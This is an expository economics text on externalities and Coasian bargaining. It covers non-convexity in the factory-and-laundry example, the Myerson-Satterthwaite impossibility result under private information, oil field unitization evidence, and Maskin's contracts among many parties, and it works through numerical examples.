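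Arrow described a person's consumption as a production process with several outputs, one for each person it affects. Ann's tree, for example, produces shade for Ann, a view for Ben and a smaller view for Cara. If each output has a market, assumption (M), the universality of markets, holds again, and so does the first welfare theorem. Arrow saw two obstacles to creating these markets.

The first obstacle is exclusion. Clean air would have to be a separate commodity for each person in a town, and a seller would have to be able to supply it to one resident and not to another. The second obstacle, which had received less attention, is that a commodity such as "Ben's enjoyment of Ann's trees" has only one possible seller and one possible buyer. Competition limits prices because a buyer who dislikes one seller's price can go to another, but Ben can buy only from Ann. Arrow observed that even if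 somebody could calculate the competitive price, nothing would push Ann and Ben towards it. Either of them may do better by holding out for a different price.

Arrow used Sidgwick's lighthouse example to separate the two obstacles. Suppose the keeper knows when each ship will need the light, and only one ship is ever within range. The keeper can then easily exclude a ship that has not paid by switching off the light as it approaches. But there is still only one seller and one buyer, so neither faces competition. If bargaining is also expensive, it may be best to run the light for free.

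Sometimes only the total matters, as when Ben cares how many handsome houses the street has but not who owns them. He should then be willing to pay any owner the same price for improving one. His market now has many sellers but still only one buyer, because Cara's pleasure in the same houses is a different commodity.

Creating a market for every effect also requires deciding what counts as an effect. If people spend money campaigning against other people's drug-taking, it apparently lowers their utility, even though it doesn't affect them in any other way. Arrow asked whether effects should include everything a person cares about, or whether society should disregard some of these preferences as illegitimate, and left the question open.

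### The laundry that can close

Even if people could set up all these markets and took prices as given, there might be no price at which supply equals demand. Arrow's theorem on the existence of a competitive equilibrium requires convexity as well as the usual conditions on trade. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that harmful externalities normally violate convexity because a victim's losses are limited. For example, once smoke has driven a firm out of business, more smoke does it no further harm.

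Suppose a factory earns 5.5q − q²/2 from q units of output. Its smoke costs the laundry next door 2 per unit, and the laundry would earn 10 in clean air. Since the laundry closes rather than run at a loss, its profit is

max(0, 10 − 2q).

It earns 10 when q is 0 and nothing when q is 10. Convexity would require it to earn at least the average of these, 5, when q is 5, but it closes before q reaches 5.

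Now let the laundry sell the factory permission to smoke at a fixed price per unit. At a price of zero, the laundry sells nothing, while the factory wants 5.5 units. At any price above zero, however small, the laundry does best by closing and offering an unlimited number of units, since smoke then costs it nothing. But the factory never wants more than 5.5 units, so no price clears the market.

Arrow had noted that non-convexities hardly matter if they are small compared with the whole economy. When thousands of firms supply a good, one firm switching abruptly between producing and closing makes little difference. But this does not apply to the smoke, because the laundry is the only seller in that market, so its decision to close changes the entire supply.

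Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accepted that Arrow's markets fail in this way but blamed the design of the markets rather than externalities as such. In their model, property rights are explicit and people directly trade the rights to pollute. Smith and Conley (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, extended this to firms that suffer from externalities and found that they could then prove an equilibrium exists with fairly standard methods. Papandreou (2003), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, likewise denied that harmful externalities have any special connection with non-convexity.

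To see how such a repair might work for the laundry, suppose the law creates only 4 units of smoke rights and gives them all to the laundry. At a price of 2, the laundry is equally happy to sell any number of them, because it loses 2 on each unit of smoke and cannot sell enough to make closing worthwhile. The factory buys 3.5 units, and the market clears. With 6 units of rights, however, no price clears the market. Below a price of about 1.67 the laundry sells none, and above it the laundry closes and sells all 6, while the factory wants about 3.8 at that price. A fixed stock of rights prevents unlimited offers, but in this example it leads to the efficient output only if the stock is between 3.5 and 5 units, so whoever creates the rights has to know roughly how much smoke would make the laundry close.

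Murty's *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities* (2010) reconciled the two sides by distinguishing commodities that people can produce from those they cannot. Non-convexities accompany harmful things that firms produce, such as pollution, but not the non-producible commodities in Boyd and Conley's model.

### Two peaks

The same non-convexity can mislead a government that uses taxes. The table adds up the two firms' profits at different levels of factory output.

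| Factory output | Factory's profit | Laundry's profit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.5 | 13.125 | 3 | 16.125 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 5.5 | 15.125 | 0 | 15.125 |

Joint surplus has two local peaks, levels of factory output from which any small change reduces the surplus. The higher peak is at 3.5 units, with both firms open. The lower peak, with the laundry closed, is at 5.5 units, which is how much the factory produces if it pays nothing for its smoke.

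A tax of 2 would reduce output to 3.5. But an inspector who visits the factory when it is producing 5.5 finds no laundry next door and measures a marginal damage of zero. A tax equal to the measured damage is therefore also zero, and the factory keeps producing 5.5. Repeating the measurement, which worked well for the two firms with interacting costs, does not help here. A small experimental tax would wrongly suggest that no tax is needed, because reducing output slightly from 5.5 lowers the factory's profit and benefits nobody.

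The government also can't assume that the laundry should be open. If the laundry would earn only 8 in clean air instead of 10, joint surplus at 3.5 units would fall to 14.125 while the other peak stayed at 15.125, so closing the laundry would be better. Yet marginal damage would still be 2 while the laundry was open and zero while it was closed. If the government began with a tax of 2, inspectors would find an open laundry losing 2 per unit of smoke and conclude that the tax was right. Prices and taxes reflect the effect of one more unit, but the choice between the peaks depends on total profits. Baumol and Oates, in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter of their book on environmental policy, treat this as a general problem for harmful externalities.

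Bargaining can avoid the trap if the two firms negotiate over complete plans. In the example where the laundry earns 10 in clean air, suppose the factory is free to smoke. Going from 5.5 units to 3.5 costs the factory 2 and lets the laundry open and earn 3, so both gain if the laundry pays the factory any amount between 2 and 3. More generally, Chavas finds in *Coase Revisited* that the Coase theorem still holds under non-convexity, because maximising the parties' total profit is still the efficient way to manage an externality. Coase's own examples often involved such choices, like whether a farmer should leave a field empty or residents should move away from a factory.

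But the firms would fail if they negotiated one small step at a time. Cutting output from 5.5 to 5 costs the factory 0.125 and gains the laundry nothing, so the laundry would not pay for the first step. With the weaker laundry, small steps could instead leave too little smoke. If that laundry may forbid all smoke, the factory can buy permission unit by unit until its output reaches 3.5, where the next bit of smoke costs the laundry more than it earns the factory. To reach the better peak, the factory has to offer the laundry a single payment to close. The closure would be worth 2 to the factory and cost the laundry its remaining profit of 1.

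Governments could try something similar by proposing a quantity together with a way of paying for it. Murty shows that with non-convexities, an equilibrium based on prices alone, such as one with a corrective tax, may not be Pareto-efficient. As a remedy, she points to an idea from Duncan Foley's work in the late 1960s, which combines prices with quantities and requires unanimous consent. Under such a procedure, both firms in the example would vote to cut output from 5.5 to 3.5 in return for a payment of 2.5.

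Whole-plan bargaining still needs someone to propose the plan. At 5.5 units the laundry is closed, so nobody's accounts show the profit of 3 it could make. An owner who has just closed a laundry knows roughly what reopening would be worth and can make the factory an offer. If the smoke has kept any laundry from ever opening on the site, there may be nobody to make that offer.

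## Bargaining when each side hides its costs and benefits

A laundry owner who offers to pay a factory for cleaner air has a reason to understate what it is worth to the laundry. In the last example, cutting the smoke cost the factory 2 and was worth 3 to the laundry, so any payment between 2 and 3 would have helped both. But the laundry's owner would rather pay 2.1 than 2.9, and the factory's owner would rather receive 2.9. If neither can check the other's accounts, the laundry's owner may insist that clean air is worth only 2.2 and the factory's owner that the cut would cost 2.8, and the deal falls through.

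A party has *private information* when the other parties cannot observe facts about its costs or benefits. Private information can prevent agreement even when the entitlement is clear, the parties are neighbors, and talking costs them nothing.

### Why both sides shade their offers

Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, uses Meade's beekeeper and apple grower to explain the problem. Suppose one more hive would be worth b to the grower, whose trees the bees pollinate, and would cost the beekeeper c after honey sales. The beekeeper decides how many hives to keep, so the grower offers a fee, f, without knowing c. Offering b would be efficient, because the beekeeper would accept whenever b exceeded c, but it would leave the grower with no gain. A grower who wants to gain something must offer less than b, and sometimes the cost turns out to lie between the two (b > c > f),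 so the beekeeper refuses even though the hive was worth keeping. Similarly, a beekeeper who names the fee will ask for more than c and lose some worthwhile deals.

To measure the loss, suppose b and c are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both parties know these odds, but each knows only their own number. If they kept the hive exactly when b was larger than c, they would keep it half the time and gain an average of 1/3 when they did, so the expected joint surplus would be 1/6.

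The beekeeper accepts a fee of f with probability f, so a grower who gains b from the hive expects a net gain of f(b − f), which is largest when f = b/2. With this offer, the two sides agree to keep the hive only a quarter of the time. On average, the grower gains 1/12 and the beekeeper 1/24. Their combined gain is 1/8 out of a possible 1/6, so they lose a quarter of the possible surplus.

They could also use a procedure that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Both write down a price at the same time, and if the grower's price is higher, they keep the hive and the grower pays the average of the two. In one Nash equilibrium, the grower writes 2b/3 + 1/12 and the beekeeper writes 2c/3 + 1/4. A grower with a benefit of 0.8 offers about 0.62, a beekeeper with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65, and they miss a gain of 0.2. They agree only when b exceeds c by at least 1/4, which gives an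 expected joint surplus of 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary procedure can do better with these odds. The procedure does not guarantee this result, because it has another equilibrium in which the grower always writes 0, the beekeeper always writes 1, and they never agree.

| Procedure | They keep the hive when | How often | Expected joint surplus | Share of the maximum |
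|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | b > c | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary procedure | b − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Grower makes a single offer | c ≤ b/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed fee of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | b − c ≥ 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

With a fixed fee, the parties only say yes or no, and neither can gain by lying because their answers don't change the fee. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) found that a fixed price can always capture at least half of the possible gains if the median cost is below the median benefit. In the last row, the two parties can deal only through a broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that such a broker makes the most money by blocking many worthwhile deals, and in this example the broker also keeps half of the remaining surplus.

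### Why no voluntary procedure is fully efficient

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns one buyer and one seller bargaining over a single indivisible item. It shows that, under the following assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which they make every worthwhile deal and no others. The two parties' values for the item are independent, and each may fall anywhere within some interval. The intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. Both parties care only about their average gain in money, and no outsider contributes any. Each knows their own value before deciding whether to take part, and will refuse if they expect to lose.

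The proof begins by showing that it is enough to study procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose both parties tell a coordinator their values in confidence, and the coordinator then does for each of them what they would have done in the original bargaining. Anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by acting differently in the original bargaining. But nobody could have, because the original bargaining was assumed to be in equilibrium.

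Let U(b) be the expected gain of a grower whose benefit is b. With efficient decisions and the odds above, this grower gets the hive with probability b, which is the chance that the cost is lower. A grower with a slightly larger benefit, b + d, could pretend that it was b. This grower would get the hive equally often for the same payments, but would value it at d more each time. Honesty must pay at least as well as this pretence, so U has to rise by about b × d. The opposite temptation, to pretend to a larger benefit, keeps it from rising any faster. Adding up these small steps gives

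U(b) = U(0) + b²/2,

which averages U(0) + 1/6. By the same reasoning, a beekeeper with cost c expects

V(c) = V(1) + (1 − c)²/2,

which averages V(1) + 1/6. Together the two expect U(0) + V(1) + 1/3. But efficient decisions create a surplus of only 1/6, and nobody else is paying in, so

U(0) + V(1) = −1/6.

At least one of these two numbers is negative, so either a grower with no use for the hive or a beekeeper with the highest cost would expect to lose and would refuse to take part.

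In this example, each party is honest only if, on average, they receive the whole surplus on top of whatever their least promising type gets. Paying both of them the whole surplus takes twice as much money as the deal creates, so an outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6. For other odds, let C(t) be the chance that the cost is below t and B(t) the chance that the benefit is. The smallest sufficient subsidy is then

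∫ C(t)(1 − B(t)) dt,

taken from the lowest possible benefit to the highest possible cost.

If these ranges do not overlap, no subsidy is needed. Suppose everyone knew that Coase's doctor would lose more than $150 by moving and that the confectioner would lose less than $150 by stopping the machinery. The doctor could then offer $150 for quiet, and the confectioner would accept. Neither would need to know the other's exact loss.

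The theorem also depends on the assumption that values can fall anywhere in an interval. In an example by Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces that trade. If there is any chance, however small, of values in between, full efficiency becomes impossible and some surplus is lost. The size of the loss depends on how likely the different values are. If values in between are rare, the price of 2 rarely fails, so the expected loss is small.

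Most externalities involve a quantity, such as tons of smoke, rather than a single hive. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had already shown in 1979 that efficiency and voluntary participation can also conflict when the efficient quantity varies smoothly with people's values.

Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility result also depends on assuming quasi-linear preferences, which rules out wealth effects. If wealth effects or risk aversion are strong enough, two privately informed parties can trade efficiently. Wealth effects can therefore support the Coase theorem's efficiency claim, even though they undermine its invariance claim.

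### An efficient scheme that people may want to refuse

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a scheme that achieves full efficiency without a subsidy, as long as nobody can refuse to join. Each party's payment depends on how much their report harms or benefits the other party on average.

For the hive, both parties report their values and keep the hive if the reported b exceeds the reported c. Whether they keep it or not, the grower pays the beekeeper

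1/4 + (b² − c²)/2.

A grower who reports r gets the hive with probability r. The part of the payment that depends on the report is r²/2, which equals the average cost that the report imposes on the beekeeper, so the scheme internalises the report's effect. The grower's expected gain from reporting r, br − r²/2, is largest when r equals b, so the grower does best by reporting honestly. The beekeeper does too.

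Before the grower and beekeeper learn their values, each expects to gain 1/12, half of the full 1/6. But a grower whose benefit is 0 pays 1/12 on average and never gets a hive. Growers with benefits below about 0.41 and beekeepers with costs above about 0.59 would prefer no agreement. Reducing the 1/4 in the formula would let more growers gain from the agreement, but beekeepers would receive less. The scheme can still be voluntary if both sign the contract before they know their values.

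### Farrell and the ill-informed official

In *Information and the Coase Theorem*, Farrell (1987) replied to those who called the Coase theorem a tautology that it matters only if efficient negotiation is likely. Farrell also doubted that it was useful to blame every failure on a "bargaining imperfection". According to Maskin, Farrell regarded the deals lost through private information as a counterexample to the theorem. A government could recover the lost surplus by imposing d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme, though one party might end up worse off than without an agreement.

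This argument refutes the claim that clear entitlements and free bargaining are enough for efficiency. It does not refute versions of the theorem that also require the parties to know each other's payoffs, but it shows how much that requirement excludes. The government's advantage here is its power to compel people to take part, since it knows only the odds about the hive. Maskin attributes the loss to monopoly power, because a lone buyer and a lone seller would shade their offers for ordinary goods too.

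Maskin adds that the grower's low offer is efficient in a weaker sense, because there is no other contract that both parties would be certain to prefer. The stronger standard, expected joint surplus, makes sense if people sometimes cause externalities and sometimes suffer from them, and so want rules that work best on average.

Farrell also compared bargaining with the decisions of a "bumbling bureaucrat" who has only limited information. In the hive example, the average benefit and the average cost are both 1/2, so an official who knows only how likely each benefit and cost is produces an expected surplus of zero, whether he orders the hive or forbids it. The grower's single offer produces an expected surplus of 1/8.

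Now suppose the benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, while the cost still runs from 0 to 1. Full efficiency would yield about 0.521. An official who always orders the hive achieves 0.5, because the order is seldom a serious mistake. If the beekeeper may refuse, the grower's best single offer yields only 0.406, and even the best voluntary procedure yields about 0.473. The comparison depends on how good the official's guess is. In Coase's cases, where nobody knew whether the doctor or the confectioner stood to lose more, an official would have had little basis for a guess.

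### Why the entitlement affects efficiency

The official can do better than issuing an order by giving the grower the right to the hive and letting the beekeeper buy a release. With benefits from 0.5 to 1.5, a beekeeper whose cost is above 0.5 will offer the grower a payment, and some growers will accept it. Expected surplus is then about 0.516, compared with 0.406 when the beekeeper holds the right and the grower makes the offer. Without private information, joint surplus would have been the same whoever held the right.

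Who holds the right also affects how often the hive stays. With the original odds, it stays half the time under the efficient rule. If the beekeeper holds the right and the grower makes a single offer, it stays a quarter of the time. If the grower holds the right and the beekeeper makes the offer, it stays three quarters of the time. The two entitlements are equally wasteful here, but each makes the no-deal outcome more common than it would be under the efficient rule.

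In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that divided ownership can remove the waste. Suppose the doctor has a right to quiet on half of all working days, and the confectioner may make noise on the other half. Control of all the days is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to each of them, and control of half the days is worth half as much. Again, the two amounts are independent and every amount is equally likely. Each writes down a price for all the days, and whoever writes the higher price buys the other's days for half of that price.

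Someone who writes too high a price may overpay, and someone who writes too low a price may sell for too little. In equilibrium each person writes two thirds of their true value, so the one who values the days more always gets them. Even the person with the least to gain, whose value is 1/2, expects to be better off by 1/24.

The shares do not have to be equal. If one person owns a share s, the least satisfied types of the two people can together expect at most

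s(1 − s) − 1/6.

This is zero or more when s is between about 0.21 and 0.79. When s is 0 or 1, it is −1/6, the same shortfall as with the hive. The remedy assumes that the disputed thing can be divided and that half of it is worth half as much as the whole, so it would not help a doctor who cannot run a practice on alternate days.

In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman (1999) extended the search for efficient entitlements to public goods, and found some structures of rights under which voluntary bargaining succeeds and others that need slight coercion. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston (2016) identified a wide class of entitlements under which efficient bargaining is impossible. One of their conditions is that a party may be of a type whose absence would not change the efficient decision and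 which is also the worst type for the others to face. A grower with no use for the hive fits this description, but neither party does when each owns half the working days, because the efficient decision then always moves days from one to the other.

Segal and Whinston also studied liability rules, which let a polluter do harm in return for a fixed payment. Suppose a factory's gain from smoke and its neighbour's harm both follow the same odds as in the hive example, and the factory must pay 1/2, the average harm, whenever it smokes. It will smoke when its gain is above 1/2, which produces an expected surplus of 1/8 without any negotiation. Segal and Whinston found that when the parties can also bargain, the best payment is often still close to the average harm. But a very small payment produces less surplus than no payment, so a government moving away from a simple right to pollute may do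 better to introduce a large payment than a small one.

### Private information in the laboratory

McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, tested these predictions with a two-person bargaining game. They compared pairs who had complete information with pairs in which each person's payoffs were private. With private information, outcomes were significantly less efficient and more biased towards what would have happened without agreement, and negotiations often broke down. McKelvey and Page rejected the Coase theorem under private information in favour of a generalised version of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which predicts all three effects.

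The bias towards the initial entitlement is the more informative result, because shaded offers would produce it. In the hive example, the parties kept the hive a quarter or three quarters of the time, depending on the initial entitlement. People may also bargain inefficiently because they are tired, careless or stubborn, but there is no obvious reason why these failings should get worse just when payoffs are private.

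A 2007 review by Colin Camerer and Eric Talley, which Deryugina and colleagues summarise, found that people in experiments are less willing to trade when information is asymmetric. The effect was weaker when property rights were less secure. This fits the theory of divided ownership, in which people bargain better when neither side starts with full ownership.

### Oil owners who could not agree on shares

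American oil fields offer evidence with far more money at stake. A field often lies under land leased by many firms, and a firm owns oil only after bringing it to the surface. Because oil moves underground, each firm has a reason to drill quickly and drain its neighbours' leases. This wastes money on wells and releases the natural pressure that drives the oil up, leaving some oil trapped for good. In the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1952.

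The firms can avoid this through *unitization*, in which one firm operates the whole field and all share the net revenue. In 1957 a trade journal estimated that fully unitized fields recovered 44 per cent of their oil and partly unitized ones 39 per cent. When firms in the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree on a single unit, they formed 28 smaller ones. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between these units, they drilled 427 additional wells at a cost of about $156 million.

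Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, concluded that private negotiations for joint operation generally fail, mainly because firms have different information about what their leases are worth. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explained that the firms have to fix their shares permanently, because after unitization nobody can tell which lease the oil would have come from. Each firm bases its claim partly on its own wells and records, which its rivals cannot verify. In the Prentice field, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

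Suppose an oil field would yield 100 under a single operator. If the firms keep competing, one expects to get 45, based on its records, and another expects 60, based on its own. These add up to 105, so no division of 100 will satisfy both, even if neither firm is exaggerating. In the hive example, each party knew their own value exactly, but oil firms may honestly disagree about the same rock, and they may also hide what they know to get a larger share.

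The best evidence that hidden information is the obstacle comes from the timing of negotiations. Before anyone drills, no firm knows whether its lease is better than the others, so the firms can divide the revenue by acreage. On federal land, which includes most of Wyoming, the government encouraged them to unitize at that stage. Oklahoma and Texas allowed unitization only after drilling had shown where the oil was. In Oklahoma, firms with 63 per cent of the acreage could force the others to join, while Texas required everyone to agree.

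| Share of state output from fully unitized fields | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 58% | 64% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Texas | 0% | 7% | 20% |

The Texas figure for 1948 shows little about bargaining, because the state's antitrust laws effectively prohibited unitization until 1949. But the gaps between states persisted long afterwards. Libecap and Wiggins estimated that in 1975, after allowing for field size and depletion, federal policy put Wyoming's share 59 percentage points above that of Texas, and Oklahoma's rules added 14 points to its own share.

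The federal government also gave longer leases to firms that unitized and exempted them from acreage limits, which might explain Wyoming's lead. But on older federal fields, where drilling had come first, firms could earn the same exemption and still negotiated as slowly and unsuccessfully as in Texas. The Salt Creek field, Wyoming's largest, was discovered in 1917 but not unitized until 1939. This comparison makes it much more likely that firms failed to agree because of what they had learned by drilling. The early agreements also match the case in which the grower and the beekeeper sign before they know their values.

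The number of companies was also an obstacle to agreement. Deryugina and colleagues cite an earlier study by Libecap and Wiggins in which four or five companies could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could agree on nothing. Small firms with very productive leases had the most to gain by waiting for a better share, since they bore little of the damage that delay did to the rest of the field. Texas also let small leaseholders drill more wells per acre, an advantage they refused to give up without compensation. The firms that resisted private agreements later opposed laws that would have forced them to join, and in Texas they had enough political influence to keep the unanimity rule.

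## Maskin's case for contracts among many small parties

Maskin blamed Farrell's lost deals on market power, not on externalities. He argued that having many parties can prevent such losses, although oil firms agreed to share a field less often when it had more firms. A grower who is one of a thousand buyers cannot bring the price down by pretending to want less. Once no party is large, private contracts should bring nearly the greatest possible joint surplus, even if each party's costs and benefits are known only to them. Maskin's one condition was that the government give providers a right to collect a fee if they cannot withhold a benefit from people who do not pay.

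### When beekeepers choose whose trees to serve

Imagine n beekeepers living next to n apple growers. Each beekeeper can keep one extra hive (Maskin writes of one extra bee) at a cost c, after honey sales, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. A grower who receives x hives' worth of pollination gains

θx − x²,

where θ reflects how much the grower's trees need bees and is also equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. All these numbers are independent, and people know only their own.

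Suppose first that pollination is excludable, because beekeepers can control where their bees go. At a price p per unit, a beekeeper keeps the extra hive if c is below p, which is true of a share (p − 1)/2 of them. A grower buys until another unit is worth exactly its price, θ − 2x = p, and so buys (θ − p)/2, or nothing if θ is below p. The average over all growers is (3 − p)²/8. Supply equals demand when

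(p − 1)/2 = (3 − p)²/8, or p² − 10p + 13 = 0.

The solution between 1 and 3 is p = 5 − 2√3, or about 1.54. About 27 per cent of beekeepers then keep an extra hive. The growers with the neediest trees buy 0.73 units each, and those with θ below 1.54 buy none.

The contract fixes this price in advance. Each grower states a quantity, and each beekeeper says yes or no. Lying brings no advantage, since a grower who understates θ gets less pollination at the same price. The growers' and beekeepers' totals will seldom match exactly. With 1,000 people on each side, they would typically differ by about 16 hives, and the gap becomes negligible compared with the total as n grows. Maskin's contract closes the gap by lottery, either turning away a few willing beekeepers or compelling a few unwilling ones. Trimming the growers' orders instead would avoid the compulsion with little loss.

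The government only has to enforce the contract here. Maskin points out that beekeepers who can keep their bees away from an orchard do not need a special right to pollination, although even committed followers of Coase expect the government to define property rights.

This part of the argument is sound, but it assumes that any hive can serve any grower equally well. The neighbour of a smoky factory cannot buy cleaner air from a different factory. Arrow's worry about markets with one buyer and one seller still applies there, however many factories and neighbours a country has.

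### When the bees fly everywhere

Now suppose that beekeepers cannot control their bees, so that each extra hive provides 1/n of a unit of pollination to every grower. If a share x of the beekeepers keep an extra hive, every grower gets x units. One more hive is worth (θ − 2x)/n to a grower, and since θ averages 2, it is worth about 2 − 2x to all the growers together. Beekeepers should therefore keep the hive if their cost is below a cut-off c* that satisfies

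c* = 2 − 2x, with x = (c* − 1)/2.

This gives c* = 3/2 and x = 1/4. The pollination is worth 2/4 − 1/16 = 7/16 to each grower on average. The hives cost between 1 and 3/2, or 5/4 on average, which comes to 5/16 per grower. Joint surplus is therefore 1/8 per grower-beekeeper pair, compared with about 0.20 in the excludable case, where the bees went to the trees that needed them most.

Maskin's contract pays 3/2 to every beekeeper who agrees to keep an extra hive, and about a quarter of the beekeepers will agree. Three growers pay for each hive, at 1/2 each. About three quarters of the growers, chosen at random, have to pay, so the average payment across all growers is 3/8.

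Growers do not report θ, their need for bees, under the contract. One report among thousands would hardly change the number of hives, so if payments depended on the reports, every grower would give whichever report cost least. Growers who need bees badly therefore pay no more, on average, than growers who barely need them.

A grower has an obvious reason not to sign. The other growers will agree on nearly the same number of hives anyway, so one who stays out gets the same quarter of a unit for free. If every grower reasons this way, nobody pays the beekeepers.

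Maskin's remedy is a law that entitles beekeepers to a fee from every grower who benefits, whether or not the grower has signed. Non-signers owe whatever fee the contract specifies, so the government does not have to work out the right amount, which it would have to do to set one of Pigou's taxes. The table shows how different growers can expect to fare, compared with having no contract and no extra hives.

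| Grower's θ | Signs | Stays out, no right to charge | Stays out, must pay the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

The right to charge changes every grower's best choice from staying out to signing, because a signer pays 1/2 with a probability of three quarters, while a non-signer pays it for certain. The lottery is needed because if all signers simply paid 3/8, non-signers would also owe 3/8 and would have no reason to sign.

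Maskin says the argument works the same way for harmful effects. Factories that reduce their smoke could then charge a fee to everyone who breathes it, including people who never agreed to pay.

The signers could also misuse the right by setting the fee at 5 and collecting it from only 7.5 per cent of signers. Each signer would still pay 3/8 on average, but a non-signer would owe 5. Maskin notes in passing that the others could exploit a lone grower whose fee is "at their mercy", and adds that this would make the grower even more willing to sign. It would, but a signature given for that reason is poor evidence that the grower gains from the contract.

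### Why a veto makes large groups fail

Two earlier papers had come to the opposite conclusion about large numbers. Neeman explains both with the example of a factory that pollutes a town. In *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob 1989), each resident has a right to clean air, so the firm must compensate all of them before it can operate. Residents exaggerate the harm to get more money, and in a large town their claims exceed the firm's profit. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite 1990), a group makes a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. If the model is applied to a firm with the right to pollute, residents who want less pollution must raise the money to pay for it. They understate the harm to reduce their share of the bill, and in a large town they do not raise enough. Whichever side holds the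 right, the starting position tends to persist, even when changing it would be efficient.

An example shows how quickly agreement becomes unlikely. Suppose a plant would earn 0.6 for each resident of a town, and the damage to each resident is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the residents know their own damage, and each may veto the plant. As in the proof of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, residents must be paid extra to report their damage honestly. With this distribution of damage, the plant's expected payments are twice the damage it does. It can therefore break even only if the average damage when it runs is no more than 0.3 per resident, although running is efficient whenever the average is below 0.6. The best rule is to run when total reported damage is below a cut-off, chosen so that the plant just breaks even on average.

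| Residents | Chance that running is efficient | Highest chance of running if each has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one in a billion |

With one resident there is no loss, because the plant's earnings are publicly known and it can offer 0.6. In a large town the average damage is almost always close to 0.5, so the plant should almost certainly run, but it is nearly impossible for it to satisfy everyone. Mailath and Postlewaite found a case in which everybody knows from the start that going ahead is efficient, yet the chance of going ahead still goes to zero as the group grows.

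A single resident hardly affects the decision, so someone who claims a damage of 1 instead of 0.2 runs almost no risk of stopping the plant. The plant therefore has to pay nearly everyone as if they had suffered the greatest possible harm. Large numbers help in Maskin's excludable market because nobody can influence the price, but they do harm here because residents who can't influence the outcome have no reason to report their damage honestly.

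### What refusal means

These results do not contradict Maskin's, because they assume a different consequence of refusing to sign. In Rob's model, a resident who refuses stops the project, whereas a grower who refuses in Maskin's model changes almost nothing and still receives a bill.

Maskin does not work out who would lose compared with having no contract at all, but the answer follows from the numbers in the paper. A grower who signs can expect

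θ/4 − 1/16 − 3/8 = θ/4 − 7/16,

which is negative if θ is below 7/4. Three eighths of the growers would therefore have been better off if nobody had signed anything. Even if beekeepers received only their costs, so that each grower paid 5/16 on average, the quarter of growers with θ below 3/2 would still lose.

If each grower had a veto, there would be no extra hives. A grower with a θ of 1 would pay at most x − x² for x units, and in a large group nobody else could be induced to pay more. But even if beekeepers were paid only their costs, the hives would cost x(1 + x) per grower, which exceeds x − x² for any x above zero. A voluntary collection for the efficient quarter of a unit could raise at most 3/16 from each grower, which is half of what the contract needs, so growers have to be compelled to pay the rest.

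Dearden's *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (1997) lists the conditions that lead to failure in large groups: values are private and independent, contributions are voluntary, the budget must balance, and the group cannot exclude anyone from the benefit. Maskin's non-excludable case drops the requirement that contributions be voluntary. According to Dearden, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had already shown in 1979 that very large groups can come close to full efficiency if people cannot opt out. Maskin adds a way to do this through a private contract, with the government enforcing the fee but not choosing it. The fee still works like a tax on a grower who would rather have no extra hives.

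### When a group needs less compulsion

The collapse is less severe if even the least interested party values the first units at more than they cost. Suppose θ runs from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 3. It is then efficient for half of the beekeepers to have an extra hive. If every grower has a veto, a large group could still agree on an extra hive for a third of the beekeepers, which would achieve about 89 per cent of the possible surplus.

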